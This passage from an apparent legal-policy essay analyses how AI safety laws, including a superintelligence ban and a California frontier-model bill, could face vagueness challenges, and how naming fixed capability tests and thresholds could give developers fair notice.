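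A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. A judge would have to imagine how the characteristic might develop, decide what counts as superintelligence, and decide how likely or how direct the path must be. Prosecutors could distinguish *Johnson* because the judge would be examining a real system rather than an imagined ordinary case. The challenge would still have a reasonable chance of success.

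A law that requires knowledge can still be vague. The Supreme Court has said that a mental element, such as knowledge, can make a law less vague because it protects people who did not realise what they were doing. But a developer may know that its model speeds up AI research by 40% without knowing whether that legally counts as a great acceleration. Better forecasting would not help, because the uncertainty is about what the law means.

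The California bill had similar problems. The Senate committee wondered who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used" to compare models, and thought the bill relied too often on what was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing whether a model met the $500 million damage threshold. A test can establish that a model can break into a power grid's control system, but whether the attack would cause $400 million or $600 million of damage depends on the grid, the weather and how quickly engineers restore the power.

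Legislators can reduce vagueness by naming a test, a passing score, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. This gives developers fair notice, but it does not make the score easier to predict, and a precise test may miss the danger that worried legislators. A regulator could update the tests each year as models and methods change. Each update should apply only to runs that start after its publication, so a developer knows which scores its model must stay below when it commits to a run.
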